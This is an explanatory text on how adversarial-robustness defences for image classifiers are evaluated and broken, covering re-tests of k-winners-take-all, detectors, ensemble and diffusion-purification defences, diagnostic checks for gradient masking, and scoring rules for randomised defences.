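Yu and colleagues' attack lowers both panda logits at once, putting more weight on whichever is higher. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, one such defence had 58.61% robust accuracy against AutoAttack after about 4,900 steps. The new attack reduced this to 32.01% in 100 steps, and to 29.52% in 1,000 steps when it also targeted wrong labels. AutoAttack overestimated robust accuracy by at least 10 percentage points for all six defended models tested.

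### k-Winners-Take-All, from claim to result

The k-winners-take-all defence, which AutoAttack had already weakened, keeps only the k largest outputs of a layer and sets the rest to zero. With k = 2, (5, 1, 4, 3.9) becomes (5, 0, 4, 0). If a tiny change to the image turns the layer's original outputs into (5, 1, 3.9, 4), the result is (5, 0, 0, 4), and everything computed from it changes abruptly. The designers intended these jumps to make gradients useless.

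Tramèr and colleagues tested two released CIFAR-10 networks with perturbations of up to 8/255. The networks' designers had claimed 13.1% robust accuracy for the normally trained one and 50.0% for the adversarially trained one.

Tramèr and colleagues first looked for gaps in the designers' tests. The designers had run gradient-based attacks for only 20 to 40 steps, without repeats. They had also tried transfer attacks from a separately trained copy, which they considered the strongest kind of black-box attack. Tramèr and colleagues disagreed, because even the best transfer attacks typically succeed less than half the time and so can hardly refute a claim of 50%.

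They then ran PGD for 400 steps. The loss jumped up and down, and the attack seemed to find adversarial examples only by chance. To see why, they plotted how the network's scores changed as they moved an image very slightly in a random direction. The scores had flat stretches separated by sudden jumps. The gradient depended only on the flat stretch around the current image, not on the jumps on either side.

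This suggested measuring the slope over a wider area. A staircase is flat on every step, but comparing heights several steps apart shows which way is up. At each of the attack's 100 iterations, Tramèr and colleagues estimated the average slope around the image from 20,000 random changes to it, with a standard deviation of 8/255.

| Network | Designers' claim | Final robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
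| Ordinary training | 13.1% | 0% |
| Adversarial training | 50.0% | 0.16% |

The attack needs a lot of computing power, with 20,000 samples at each of 100 steps, or two million per image, but the threat model set no limit on it. Adversarial training alone gives a network of the same design over 40% robust accuracy, so adding k-winners-take-all made the network far less robust.

### Fooling a classifier and its detector together

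A system with a detector fails only if the classifier gives a wrong label and the detector accepts the image. An attack on the classifier alone often produces images that the detector rejects, so testing with such an attack makes the detector look effective.

Carlini and Wagner solved this by merging the two into a single classifier with an extra class, "adversarial". The ordinary classes keep their logits, and the extra class gets

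(D(x) + 1) · (highest ordinary logit)

where D(x) is positive when the detector flags the image. Suppose the highest ordinary logit is 5. If D is 0.5, the extra class scores 7.5 and wins. If D is −0.5, it scores 2.5 and loses. An ordinary attack that makes "gibbon" win in the merged classifier therefore fools both parts at once. One detector had caught 98% of attacks on handwritten digits that ignored it. The merged attack evaded it every time, and the average ℓ2 change rose only from 2.05 to 2.31.

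The merged attack did not work against every detector. One detector switched off random parts of the network and flagged images whose labels then varied. It caught 60% of the merged attack's images, because its measure of variation ranged over several orders of magnitude and no fixed weighting suited it. Carlini and Wagner then changed the loss to make many of these randomly thinned networks agree on the same wrong label, and the new attack succeeded 98% of the time.

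*The Odds are Odd*, a detector that Tramèr and colleagues re-tested, relies on a similar idea. It adds random noise to an image and measures how far the predicted label's lead over each other label shrinks:

drop = [z(x)_y − z(x)_i] − E_δ[z(x + δ)_y − z(x + δ)_i]

Here y is the predicted label, i is another label, δ is the noise and z gives the logits. The detector rejects the image if the drop is too large for any i. The designers claimed it caught 71.4% of attacks on CIFAR-10 at 8/255.

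An invented example with a rejection threshold of 1 shows why standard attacks fail.

| Image | Lead without noise | Average lead with noise | Drop | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary photograph | 3 | 2.7 | 0.3 | Accepted |
| From PGD | 17 | 6 | 11 | Rejected |
| From a smallest-change attack | 0.1 | −2 | 2.1 | Rejected |
| From PGD with EOT | 17 | 14 | 3 | Rejected |

PGD makes the network abnormally confident in the wrong label. An attack that seeks the smallest change stops just past the boundary between labels, so noise easily changes the label back. The defence's designers had tried PGD with EOT, which makes the wrong label more stable under noise but still leaves the network too confident.

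A successful attack has to produce logits like those of an ordinary photograph. Tramèr and colleagues picked an unaltered image xₜ from another class and searched for an altered image x′ that minimises

‖z(x′) − z(xₜ)‖²

The first attack always fooled the classifier, and the detector caught only 17% of the images. A second attack used EOT to match the logits under noise as well, and the detector caught none. The detector therefore rejected a smaller share of these images than of ordinary ones, some of which it rejects by mistake.

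The detector was tested only with an ordinarily trained network. Matching another image's logits is much harder on an adversarially trained network, so the detector may work better there.

A detector's catch rate means little without its false-alarm rate, because a detector that rejects everything catches every attack. One detector in the 2017 re-test caught 70% of attacks on CIFAR-10 only by rejecting 40% of ordinary images. Carlini and Wagner recommend reporting the catch rate at a false-alarm rate of 1%.

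### "Ensemble everything everywhere"

A defence from 2024 shows that these problems persist, and that re-tests can go wrong too. "Ensemble everything everywhere", by Stanislav Fort and Balaji Lakshminarayanan, makes noisy copies of an image at several resolutions and collects predictions from several layers of one network. A rule called CrossMax combines these predictions. It rescales them so that no single layer or class can dominate, then gives each class its third-highest score across the layers.

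The defence seemed promising because it needed no adversarial training and did well against AutoAttack. Attacks with no limit on how much they could change the input also produced images that resembled the target class, as they do for many robust models.

In *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense*, Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues (2024) trained the defence with its designers' code and attacked it at 8/255. CrossMax obstructed the gradients, so they built adversarial images on a version that averaged the predictions instead, then tested the images on the real defence.

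| Attack | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 88.9% | 64.1% |
| AutoAttack | 61.8% | 47.9% |
| PGD with 500 steps | 54.0% | 34.6% |
| PGD on the version without CrossMax | 32.6% | 22.2% |
| The same, with EOT | 27.5% | 19.5% |
| The same, with more steps, more averaging and another loss | 11.3% | 13.8% |
| Best of this and a second adaptive attack | 10.9% | 13.6% |

The test used only 100 images, so the margin of error on the 11% figure is about six percentage points. This is small compared with the 51-point fall on CIFAR-10.

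An earlier version of the re-test reported accuracy near zero. Fort (2025), in *A Note on Implementation Errors in Recent Adaptive Attacks Against Multi-Resolution Self-Ensembles*, explains that the attack ran in up to 20 rounds and measured each round's change from the previous round's output instead of from the original image, so the total change could reach 16/255 after two rounds and 160/255 after twenty. Zhang and colleagues acknowledged the mistake, and the table gives their corrected results. They now save the altered images and use a separate program to check them against the original images and the original defence.

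Fort also reported over 20% robust accuracy on CIFAR-100 for a stronger version of the defence. This result is preliminary and comes from a different model, so it does not contradict the 13.6%. Even if it holds, it is far below the 48% originally claimed.

### How much effort can a reader demand?

Nobody can try every attack, though Carlini and colleagues ask designers to imagine an "infinitely thorough" attacker. The re-tests suggest a more practical standard, which is to try published attacks. Tramèr and colleagues broke all thirteen defences with methods that other researchers had already published and that the designers could have used themselves. Zhang and colleagues did the same four years later.

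A reader can therefore expect designers to try as hard to break their defence as a skilled outsider would. A paper should include:

- the most plausible ways to defeat this particular defence, with an experiment for each
- attacks on the complete system and on versions with one part removed
- the attacks that broke similar defences, modified to fit this one
- evidence that more steps and more random starts no longer lower the score
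- the code and the trained model.

Releasing the code matters because outsiders also have limited time. According to Carlini and colleagues, the researchers who re-tested the 2018 defences spent five times as long rebuilding them as attacking them.

Testers also need a reason to stop strengthening an attack. Tramèr and colleagues stopped at 37% accuracy on the defence with a scoring network for each class. Doubling the number of steps to 200 and using ten random starts lowered accuracy by only about one more point. Both the defence and the attack were simple, which left fewer places for a hidden mistake. They were also reassured that unlimited attacks on the defence produced recognisable pictures, but that reason now looks weak, since "Ensemble everything everywhere" had the same property.

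Zhang and colleagues ask for especially strong evidence when a defence builds on ideas that have failed before. They don't recommend rejecting such defences outright, because adversarial training revived an idea that researchers had wrongly dismissed.

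## Checking why an attack failed

A defence may score highly because it works or because the attack was faulty. A faulty attack often produces other results that can't be right, so a tester can look for these before trusting the score.

### Results that should not occur

Carlini and colleagues give evaluators a checklist of signs that help show why an attack failed. Most of the checks compare two runs when the tester already knows which should do better.

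| Check | Expected result | Likely meaning if it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Compare PGD with one-step FGSM | PGD fools more images | PGD has a bug or a poor step size |
| Raise ε | Robust accuracy falls | The attack searches the larger range badly |
| Make ε very large | Accuracy falls to chance or below | The attack is stuck |
| Double the number of steps | Accuracy stays the same | The attack stopped too early |
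| Try a query-only attack | It does worse than white-box attacks | Gradient masking |
| Transfer images from another model | They do worse than white-box attacks | Gradient masking |
| Add random noise | It does worst of all | The other attacks can be improved |

Raising the perturbation limit ε from 4/255 to 8/255 can't help the defender, because every change allowed at 4/255 is also allowed at 8/255. If the measured accuracy goes up, the attack at 8/255 must have missed adversarial examples that it found at 4/255.

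If pixel values run from 0 to 1, an attacker with ε = 0.5 can turn every picture into the same grey square. A model that always gives this square the same label is right for at most one in ten CIFAR-10 images, so any reported accuracy above 10% at this ε is too high. With no limit on ε, the attack should always succeed, because the attacker could replace a picture of a panda with a real photograph of a gibbon.

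White-box attacks on CIFAR-10 or ImageNet at 8/255 generally converge within 100 to 1,000 steps, but Carlini and colleagues cite a case that needed a million. An attack may also converge to a poor solution, so checking whether doubling the number of steps changes the result can't detect misleading gradients.

Query-only and transferred attacks don't use the defended model's gradients, so if they succeed where a gradient-based attack fails, those gradients may be misleading. The tester should compare the attacks image by image, because their average success rates can be similar even when the query-only attack broke many images that the gradient-based attack did not. For a transfer attack, the substitute model should resemble the defended model as closely as possible. The same network without the defence is a good start, and the attacker should pick altered images that the substitute mislabels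 with high confidence.

Testing with random noise doesn't require gradients either. Carlini and colleagues suggest trying at least 10,000 random changes on each image, or a few hundred thousand on each of about a hundred images.

### A worked diagnosis

Suppose a new CIFAR-10 defence gives these results on 1,000 test images, 100 from each class. PGD starts from the original image each time.

| Attack | Budget | Robust accuracy |
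|---|---|---|
| None | – | 88% |
| Random noise | 8/255 | 85% |
| Transfer from the undefended network | 8/255 | 70% |
| FGSM | 8/255 | 66% |
| PGD, 100 steps | 8/255 | 61% |
| PGD, 200 steps | 8/255 | 61% |
| Query-only attack | 8/255 | 43% |
| PGD, 100 steps | 16/255 | 57% |
| PGD, 100 steps | 128/255 | 52% |

Most of these results look as they should for a working attack. PGD beats FGSM, extra steps change nothing, larger budgets lower accuracy, and noise and transfer attacks do worse than PGD. But the query-only attack beats PGD by 18 points, and PGD leaves 52% accuracy at a budget large enough to turn every image the same grey. The model can classify at most 100 of those grey images correctly, so PGD missed adversarial examples for at least 420 of the 520 images that the model still got right.

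The tester therefore prints the gradients and finds that they are exactly zero for those 520 images. PGD never moves these images, whatever the budget or number of steps, which is why doubling the steps made no difference. The cross-entropy gradient vanishes because the logits are very large. The tester reruns PGD with the DLR loss, and accuracy falls to 4% at 8/255 and 0% at 128/255. Both checks now pass.

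Before this repair, the tester could conclude only that the attack was faulty. A failed check doesn't prove that a defence is weak, because a badly written attack can fail the check even when the defence is sound.

### Gradient-free attacks in 2018

The comparison with gradient-free attacks draws heavily on *Adversarial Risk and the Dangers of Evaluating Against Weak Attacks* by Uesato, O'Donoghue and colleagues (2018). They called the gap between a model's measured and true robustness its "obscurity" to the attack, and adapted SPSA, an older optimisation method, to reveal it.

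SPSA shifts every colour value up or down by a small amount δ, choosing each direction at random. It then makes the opposite shifts and compares the two outputs:

estimated slopes = v · (f(x + δv) − f(x − δv)) / 2δ

Here f is the quantity the attacker wants to lower, and v is the random pattern of +1s and −1s. The one-pixel panda classifier, whose score is 3 · red − 2 · green + blue − 10, shows how the estimates combine.

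| Pattern v (red, green, blue) | Score difference / 2δ | Estimated slopes |
|---|---|---|
| (+1, −1, +1) | 6 | (6, −6, 6) |
| (+1, +1, +1) | 2 | (2, 2, 2) |
| (+1, +1, −1) | 0 | (0, 0, 0) |
| (+1, −1, −1) | 4 | (4, −4, −4) |
| Average | | (3, −2, 1) |

The average recovers the true slopes without access to the weights. It also works if the defence rounds each value to a multiple of 4, as long as δ is large enough to cross the flat stretches. With δ = 4, the pixel (120, 200, 64) gives the same four estimates.

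Uesato and colleagues first repeated the kind of test each defence's designers had used, then attacked the defence with a method suited to it. They used 1,000 images per defence, except for PixelDefend, which was so slow that they used 100.

| Defence | Dataset and budget | Earlier kind of test | Stronger test | Stronger attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PixelDefend (purification) | CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 75% | About 10% | SPSA |
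| JPEG compression | ImageNet, 2/255 | 15% | 0% | SPSA |
| Guided denoiser (purification) | ImageNet, 2/255 | 75% | 0% | PGD on the whole system |
| Random resizing and padding | ImageNet, 2/255 | 36% | About 1% | Averaged gradients |

The earlier attack therefore overestimated PixelDefend's robustness by at least 65 percentage points. Gradient-based attacks broke two of the four defences, so the earlier tests had failed for more than one reason. Adversarial training remained effective, with 47% accuracy under PGD and 51% under SPSA. PGD failed and SPSA succeeded on only 0.2% of images.

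A gradient-free attack can be too weak to reveal gradient masking. On 100 ImageNet photographs, an undefended network still had 29% accuracy when SPSA averaged 256 estimates per step, 2% with 2,048 and 0% with 8,192. A tester who used 256 might find that PGD lowers accuracy more than SPSA does and wrongly rule out gradient masking.

Recent studies still rely on such comparisons. *Adversarial Robustness of Kernel Machines* (2026) compared SPSA with PGD on two neural networks and on classifiers that measure similarity to training examples. It found signs of masking in only one type of model, the Laplace RFC. For most models, SPSA took the average of only 16 gradient estimates at each step. The images had only 784 values, so they needed fewer estimates than photographs do, but the signs of masking in the Laplace RFC are stronger evidence than the absence of signs in the other models.

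*Fluently Lying* (2026) applies the transfer check to an object detector, EMS-YOLO. Transferred images had almost no effect while white-box attacks had a large effect, which is evidence against masking. But transferred images can also fail because the substitute is too different from the target. The study included no query-based attacks and left the full AutoAttack suite to future work.

### Planting an adversarial example

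A more direct check is to run the attack on a model that certainly has an adversarial example. Carlini and colleagues had recommended trying new attacks on deliberately broken models. Zimmermann, Brendel and colleagues (2022), in *Increasing Confidence in Adversarial Robustness Evaluations*, turned this into a standard test that changes the defended model as little as possible. For each test image, it works as follows:

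1. Make 999 copies with random changes that stay a little inside the budget, and one copy in which every colour value has moved by the full budget.
2. Keep the whole defended network except its last layer. Train a new last layer to answer "A" for the original and the 999 copies, and "B" for the remaining copy. Skip the image if the layer can't separate them perfectly.
3. Move the dividing line very close to the "B" copy, so that few other changes produce that answer.
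4. Run the evaluation's own attack on the new model, starting from the original image. An answer of "B" within the budget is a success.
5. Try a similar number of random changes. If these succeed almost as often, the task is too easy to be informative.

The attack passes if it succeeds on at least 95% of the images. A lower score means that it misses adversarial examples that certainly exist, so its failure on the real defence is weak evidence that the defence is robust.

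Zimmermann and colleagues applied the test to the published evaluations of 13 defences, using 512 CIFAR-10 images, and 11 evaluations failed. Two of those 11 were of defences that nobody had yet broken. One of these defences, by Sarkar and colleagues, had a reported robust accuracy of 60.15%, but its designers' attack found only 4% of the planted examples. The code had let some of the network's internal averages change during the attack. With those averages held constant and 75 steps instead of 20, the attack found every planted example and reduced the defence's accuracy to 1% or less.

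The other defence, by Yang and colleagues, included a detector, so it needs two versions of the test. The planted example must get past the detector in one version and be flagged by it in the other, so an attack that ignores the detector should do poorly on at least one. The designers' attack scored 26% and 63%. Zimmermann and colleagues built an attack on the classifier and detector together, which scored 99% and cut robust accuracy from 99% to below 12%.

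Two flawed evaluations passed the planted test. In one, the attack worked, but the designers had set it to move images away from the model's predicted label instead of the correct one. If the model had mistaken a panda for a gibbon, the attack could "succeed" by changing the answer back to panda. The planted test couldn't detect this because its new model always labels the original image correctly. In the other, random changes succeeded more than 75% of the time, so the task was too easy.

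The test should be neither too hard nor too easy. Zimmermann and colleagues advise starting with the hardest version and easing it until the attack succeeds almost every time, then checking that random search does much worse. On one defence, two weaker attacks found fewer planted examples as the test became harder, while FAB, the strongest of the three, kept finding them all. On the real defence, the weaker two had left robust accuracies of 32.32% and 8.16%, compared with 0.71% for FAB.

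Later attacks had broken all 13 defences, so the study can't show how often the test would reject an adequate evaluation of a sound defence. In four cases, even attacks that broke a defence failed the test. The method works best for networks with an ordinary final layer. Nearest-neighbour classifiers need a modified version, which may be impossible to build for some classifiers based on generative models.

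### Six indicators of a failed attack

The planted test shows that an attack is weak but not why. *Indicators of Attack Failure* (Pintor, Demetrio and colleagues, 2021) proposes six measurements for diagnosing the cause. A program can take them before, during and after an attack, and each one suggests a fix for the attack.

| Indicator | How the program detects it | Repair |
|---|---|---|
| Unavailable gradients | The gradient is zero or causes an error | Replace the step that blocks it (BPDA) |
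| Unstable predictions | The loss changes by at least 10% on average across 100 points very near the image | Average the gradients (EOT) |
| Silent success | The attack found an adversarial example but returned a later, harmless image | Return the best image found |
| Incomplete optimisation | At least 1% of the total improvement in the loss came in the last ten steps | Use more steps or a different step size |
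| Transfer failure | The image fools the simplified model used for the attack but not the real defence | Attack the complete defence |
| Unlimited attack fails | The attack fails even with no budget | Change the loss |

Pintor and colleagues found the third fault, silent success, in the PGD code of four widely used libraries: Foolbox, CleverHans, ART and Torchattacks. Such code can overstate a defence's robustness even when the search finds an adversarial example. For example, an attack might change the classifier's label from "panda" to "gibbon" at step 40 and back to "panda" at step 50, then return the last image and record a failure.

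They tested the indicators on seven defences, with 100 images each. Every original evaluation triggered at least one indicator, and the repairs reduced robust accuracy to 9% or less for all seven. Four examples show the range of faults.

| Defence | Main signs | Original attack | Repaired attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defensive distillation | Zero gradients | 95% | 1% |
| k-winners-take-all | Unstable predictions, silent success | 67% | 9% |
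| Ensemble of diverse networks | Incomplete optimisation | 48% | 0% |
| Deep neural rejection (a detector) | Incomplete optimisation, unlimited attack fails | 75% | 3% |

No indicator triggered for two sound evaluations, one of an ordinary network (0% robust accuracy) and one of an adversarially trained network (48%). For k-winners-take-all, two indicators stayed on after the repair, a correct sign that 9% was still too high. The repaired attack averaged 2,000 samples per step, and Tramèr and colleagues had already brought the accuracy of such networks close to zero with 20,000.

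However, a warning doesn't measure how wrong a score is. Pintor and colleagues also ran two versions of APGD on six recent defences, five of them from RobustBench. Attacks with no limit on perturbation size failed on at least two of ten images for every model, so they judged all six evaluations unreliable. But when Liu and colleagues searched for stronger attacks on 45 leading RobustBench defences, most scores barely changed. An attack may get stuck when perturbation size is unlimited and still do well at 8/255, so the tester should investigate the warning but can't treat it as proof that the defence is broken.

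An attack may have failed even if none of the indicators detects a problem. Pintor and colleagues compare their indicators to software tests, which catch known bugs but can't prove that a program has none.

### Automated diagnosis in 2026

Two studies from 2026 looked for faster or more detailed warnings, with mixed success. *Geometry Is Not Robustness* (Durgule, 2026) recorded what happened at each of PGD's 20 steps instead of only the final result. It tested three versions of one small network trained on Fashion-MNIST, a set of small greyscale pictures of clothing. For each version, it tracked the attack on 3,000 correctly classified images and measured robust accuracy on all 10,000 test images.

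| Training | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy, ε = 0.1 | Robust accuracy, ε = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 91.61% | 0.00% | 0.00% |
| Adversarial, ε = 0.1 | 86.02% | 72.98% | 8.35% |
| Adversarial, ε = 0.2 | 84.43% | 75.26% | 68.24% |

The average loss rose similarly for the two adversarially trained networks, ending at 0.388 and 0.440. Durgule concludes that a smooth loss curve does not measure robustness, and that the step at which each image first fails separates the networks better. But the curves come from attacks at ε = 0.1, where the two networks' robust accuracies differ by only 2.3 points, and the 60-point gap appears at ε = 0.2. The data therefore support the narrower conclusion that similar curves at one ε don't imply similar robustness at a larger one.

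Durgule also measured how well the gradient's direction agreed from one step to the next, on a scale from −1 to 1. At the first step, agreement averaged 0.758 for the network trained at ε = 0.1 and 0.198 for the one trained at ε = 0.2. The second network was more robust under PGD, so erratic gradients don't prove that a defence is weak. They could also mean that PGD overestimated the second network's robustness, and the study didn't run a query-only attack or AutoAttack to rule this out.

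*AUTO-ART* (Talluri, 2026) presents a program that checks for gradient masking before running slow attacks. It measures the average size of the loss gradient, the gap between white-box and black-box results, and how much the gradient changes when noise is added. If at least two of the three exceed their thresholds, it reports masking. Computing the gradient's size took 3.1 seconds for a large network, while a full AutoAttack run took about an hour and a half.

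The program detected masking in 92% of only 12 known cases, and Talluri had chosen the gradient threshold to reach that rate on the same 12. The rate on new defences could be much lower. Talluri also screened ten CIFAR-10 models from RobustBench by gradient size alone. The two above the threshold had the lowest robust accuracies of the ten, 60.27% and 43.21%. Models that are easy to fool tend to have large gradients, so this doesn't show that either model was masking its gradients. A large-gradient warning would also miss defences such as distillation, whose gradients are zero.

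### How a bad defence can pass

Carlini and colleagues warn that their checklist is neither necessary nor sufficient for a complete evaluation. Some of the strongest defences, including Mądry and colleagues' adversarial training, did not meet every item, and a useless defence could meet them all.

Most of the checks only compare attacks with one another. Suppose a defence's true robust accuracy is 5%, but a tester measures 86% under noise, 75% under transfer, 66% under a query-only attack, 63% under FGSM and 55% under PGD. Doubling the number of PGD steps leaves accuracy at 55%, and a very large perturbation budget brings it to zero. These results are all in the expected order, but the measured robust accuracy of 55% is 50 points too high.

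This can happen when a defence obstructs every attack, but by different amounts. Random choices inside the model are especially effective against query-only attacks, so those attacks may do worse than PGD even when PGD's own gradients are poor. A badly chosen substitute model weakens the transfer attack. The huge-budget check is also easy to pass, because adversarial examples become so common that even a poor search finds one.

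A mistaken loss can have a similar effect. It made AutoAttack greatly overestimate the robustness of the defence with "dummy" classes, even though AutoAttack includes a query-only attack. Yu and colleagues had to work out how the defence turned its logits into a final answer before they could find this fault.

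## Testing defences that use randomness or extra computation

A defence that makes random choices, or runs a long computation on each image, is especially easy to overrate. Diffusion purification, for example, uses an image-generating model to clean each input before classification. *DiffAttack* (2023) gives three reasons why standard attacks had failed against it: the gradients vanish or explode, computing them takes too much memory, and the defence is random. Gradients can vanish or explode because the effects of successive steps multiply. Over 20 steps, halving the gradient each time shrinks it to 0.5²⁰, or about a millionth, of its original size, while doubling it each time makes it about a million times larger.

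A randomised defence can give the same image a different label on each run, so the tester has to decide what counts as a successful attack.

### How many gradient samples to take

Averaging the gradient over several random choices (EOT) reduces the noise, and sometimes a few samples are enough. Stochastic activation pruning, a defence from 2018, randomly switches off units in each layer of a network. Its original evaluation used a single step along a single noisy gradient. *Obfuscated Gradients* averaged ten gradients at every step, fixed a numerical fault that made some gradients explode, and reduced accuracy to 0% at a perturbation size of about 8/255. Tests of diffusion purifiers commonly use 20 samples. No number suits every defence, so a tester can keep doubling the number of samples until robust accuracy stops falling.

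The attack should draw new random values at every step. The paper that proposed the random resizing defence tested it with attacks on a small, fixed set of resizing patterns. The resulting adversarial images worked on those patterns but often failed on new ones.

Carlini and colleagues recommend first running the attack with the defence's random values held constant. If the attack still fails, it probably has a fault unrelated to randomness. Once it succeeds, the tester can restore the randomness gradually and track how the success rate changes.

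Averaging over runs can also hide a weakness. Suppose raising one colour value increases the loss by 5 in half of all runs and lowers it by 5 in the other half. The average slope is zero, so the attack doesn't change that value, even though raising it might fool the model half the time. In *DiffHammer*, Wang, Fu and colleagues (2024) identified this problem in attacks on diffusion purifiers and built an attack that concentrates on the vulnerable runs.

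### What counts as a success

Suppose an adversarial image fools a randomised defence in 30% of independent runs. The result depends heavily on the scoring rule.

| The attack succeeds if the label is wrong in | Chance of success |
|---|---|
| A single run | 30% |
| Most of 50 runs | About 0.1% |
| All of ten runs | Less than 0.001% |
| At least one of ten runs | 97% |

The last figure comes from the formula

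chance of at least one success in N tries = 1 − (1 − q)ᴺ

where q is the share of runs in which the image fools the model. Here it gives 1 − 0.7¹⁰ = 0.97. Two tries are already enough for a 51% chance.

The single-run rule suits an attacker who gets one try. The majority rule is appropriate only if the deployed defence also takes a vote over that many runs. *Obfuscated Gradients* used the ten-out-of-ten rule for some defences, and random resizing still fell to 0%. A break under this rule is very convincing, but a defence that scores well under it may still be weak, because the rule would count the image in the table as defended. If attackers can resubmit an image, the tester should use the at-least-once rule and state the number of tries in the threat model. For example, a face-recognition lock that allows ten attempts should be tested with N = 10.

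The tester should measure q on new runs after the attack has finished. Suppose an attack has no effect, and the model mislabels the image in 5% of runs anyway. If the attack checks the label after each of its 100 steps and stops at the first error, it has a 99.4% chance (1 − 0.95¹⁰⁰) of appearing to succeed.

Du, Hill and Cai (2026) warn against this practice in *Memory Efficient Full-gradient Attacks (MEFA) Framework for Adversarial Defense Evaluations*. *DiffAttack* reported 46.88% robust accuracy for a diffusion purifier. Du and colleagues ran its attack, scored the finished images by their average result over 50 new purifications, and found 61.57% robust accuracy. The original score understated the defence's robustness against an attacker with one try.

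Scoring with a single run per image is fair on average but noisy. Du and colleagues repeated one test three times on the same 60 images. With one purification per image, they measured 48.33%, 56.67% and 58.33%. With 50 purifications per image, the three results ranged only from 55.00% to 58.33%.

### Attackers who keep trying

In *Randomness in ML Defenses Helps Persistent Attackers and Hinders Evaluators* (2023), Lucas, Jagielski and colleagues argue that a randomised defence is always at a disadvantage against an attacker who resubmits the same image. If the defence labels an image correctly with probability p, it labels it correctly on all N independent tries with probability pᴺ. A version with fixed random values gives the same answer every time, so resubmitting the image doesn't help the attacker.

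Suppose a defence always labels one image correctly and labels another correctly half the time. Its average accuracy is 75%. If an attacker can try each image ten times and needs only one wrong label, the chance that the defence labels the second image correctly every time is 0.5¹⁰, or about 0.1%, and the average drops to about 50%. If the designer fixes the random values in advance, the defence labels the second image either correctly every time or wrongly every time, so the expected accuracy stays at 75%.

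Lucas and colleagues measured the effect of repeated tries on randomised smoothing, a defence that classifies many noisy copies of an image and takes a vote. They collected 100,000 noisy classifications of each CIFAR-10 test image and grouped them into votes. As the number of tries increased, the non-random version's accuracy stayed constant but the randomised version's fell, even with 100 copies per vote. The attacker did not have to alter the images. An ordinary image that the model mislabels 5% of the time has about a 40% chance of being mislabelled at least once in ten tries, so testers should give clean images as many tries as adversarial ones.

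Fixing the random values also makes a defence easier to test. Lucas and colleagues use a method they call a subspace grid-sweep. The tester picks one to six directions in which the image may change, tries a grid of points along them, and checks whether PGD finds the same vulnerable images. On an undefended network, PGD with ten restarts found every image that any method had shown to be vulnerable. On a k-winners-take-all network, PGD found 86% and the grid found 95%, which is a sign of gradient masking. The grid covers a tiny part of the possible changes, so it can expose a faulty attack but can't establish that a defence works.

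### How diffusion purification works

A diffusion model learns to generate images by removing noise in many small steps. Nie, Guo and colleagues (2022), in *Diffusion Models for Adversarial Purification*, turned this into a defence called DiffPure:

1. Add random noise to the incoming image.
2. Use the diffusion model to remove the noise step by step.
3. Give the result to an ordinary classifier.

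The first step computes

x(t*) = √α · x + √(1 − α) · noise

where t* sets how much noise the defence adds, and α shrinks from 1 towards 0 as t* grows. With a common noise schedule and a tenth of the full process, α is about 0.90. If colour values run from −1 to 1, as they usually do in diffusion models, the noise has a standard deviation of about 0.32. This equals about 41 steps on the usual scale of 0 to 255, roughly five times an attacker's budget of 8. The hope is that this much noise drowns the adversarial pattern but leaves the panda recognisable. Too little noise leaves the pattern intact, and too much destroys the panda.

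Nie and colleagues proved that adding noise brings the overall distributions of clean and adversarial images closer together. This doesn't guarantee that any particular adversarial image returns to its original class, and an attacker who knows the defence can look for patterns that survive both the noise and the cleaning.

DiffPure needs no adversarial training and works with existing classifiers. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, Nie and colleagues reported 70.64% robust accuracy, about five points more than the best comparable adversarially trained network. On ImageNet at 4/255, they reported 40.93% with a ResNet-50 classifier and 44.39% with the larger WideResNet-50-2.

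### The memory problem

Backpropagation needs the intermediate results of every calculation, so the memory it uses grows with the number of denoising steps. According to *Towards Robust Defense against Customization via Protective Perturbation Resistant to Diffusion-based Purification* (2025), a 2 GB model needed up to 25 GB for five steps on images of 256 by 256 pixels. Lee and Kim (2023), in *Robust Evaluation of Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification*, could fit at most 20 steps into 40 GB, even with CIFAR-10's small images.

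Researchers have tried four ways around this limit.

| Method | How the attacker gets a gradient | Drawback |
|---|---|---|
| BPDA | Pretends that purification leaves the image unchanged | The gradient is badly wrong |
| Adjoint method | Solves a second equation that traces the process backwards | Numerical errors distort the gradient |
| Surrogate process | Uses fewer, longer denoising steps | The gradient belongs to a slightly different defence |
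| Checkpointing | Saves the image after each step and recomputes the rest | It takes about twice as long |

BPDA works well against JPEG compression or blurring, which change an ordinary photograph very little. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (2026) shows that diffusion purifiers make much larger changes even to clean images, so treating them as if they did nothing gives a poor gradient.

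Checkpointing gives the exact gradient of the whole process. On the forward pass, the attacker saves only the partly cleaned image and the random noise at each step. On the backward pass, the attacker loads the last saved image, recomputes that step, finds its gradient, and frees the memory before moving to the previous step. The attacker multiplies these gradients using the chain rule to get the full gradient. Du and colleagues tested this on a purifier with 1,500 steps. Ordinary backpropagation ran out of memory beyond 150 steps, while checkpointing used the same amount of graphics memory regardless of the number of steps.

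### What better gradients revealed

Lee and Kim attacked DiffPure, a diffusion purifier, with PGD and compared ways of computing the gradients. Robust accuracy was 74.38% with the adjoint method, which Nie and colleagues had used, but only 46.84% with a surrogate process. For GDMP, another diffusion purifier, replacing BPDA with a surrogate process lowered robust accuracy from 75.59% to 24.06%.

Later tests with exact gradients gave similar results for DiffPure on CIFAR-10 at 8/255.

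| Test | Gradient method | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Nie and colleagues, 2022 | Adjoint | 70.64% |
| Lee and Kim, 2023 | Surrogate process | 46.84% |
| *ADBM*, 2024 | Checkpointing | 45.83% |
| Du and colleagues, 2026 | Checkpointing | 42.75% |
| Du and colleagues, 2026 | BPDA | 86.08% |

*ADBM* (2024) proposes its own purifier and re-tests DiffPure for comparison. The three lowest figures largely agree, given that they come from different sets of images and the margin of error for about 500 images is roughly four percentage points. The last two rows show how much the gradient matters, since the same team measured a 43-point difference on the same 510 images.

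These results reverse the comparison with adversarial training. Lee and Kim list an adversarially trained network of the same design with 63.38% robust accuracy under AutoAttack, more than 16 points above DiffPure. Purification also made some robust classifiers worse. One adversarially trained network scored 69.03% alone, 58.24% with purification in front of it, and 52.97% when the purification used more noise.

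AutoAttack was a poor choice for testing these defences. With the surrogate gradient, it left DiffPure with 63.60% accuracy, while PGD with averaged gradients (EOT) reduced accuracy to 46.84%. Lee and Kim therefore recommend PGD with EOT, using exact gradients where memory allows and a surrogate process otherwise.

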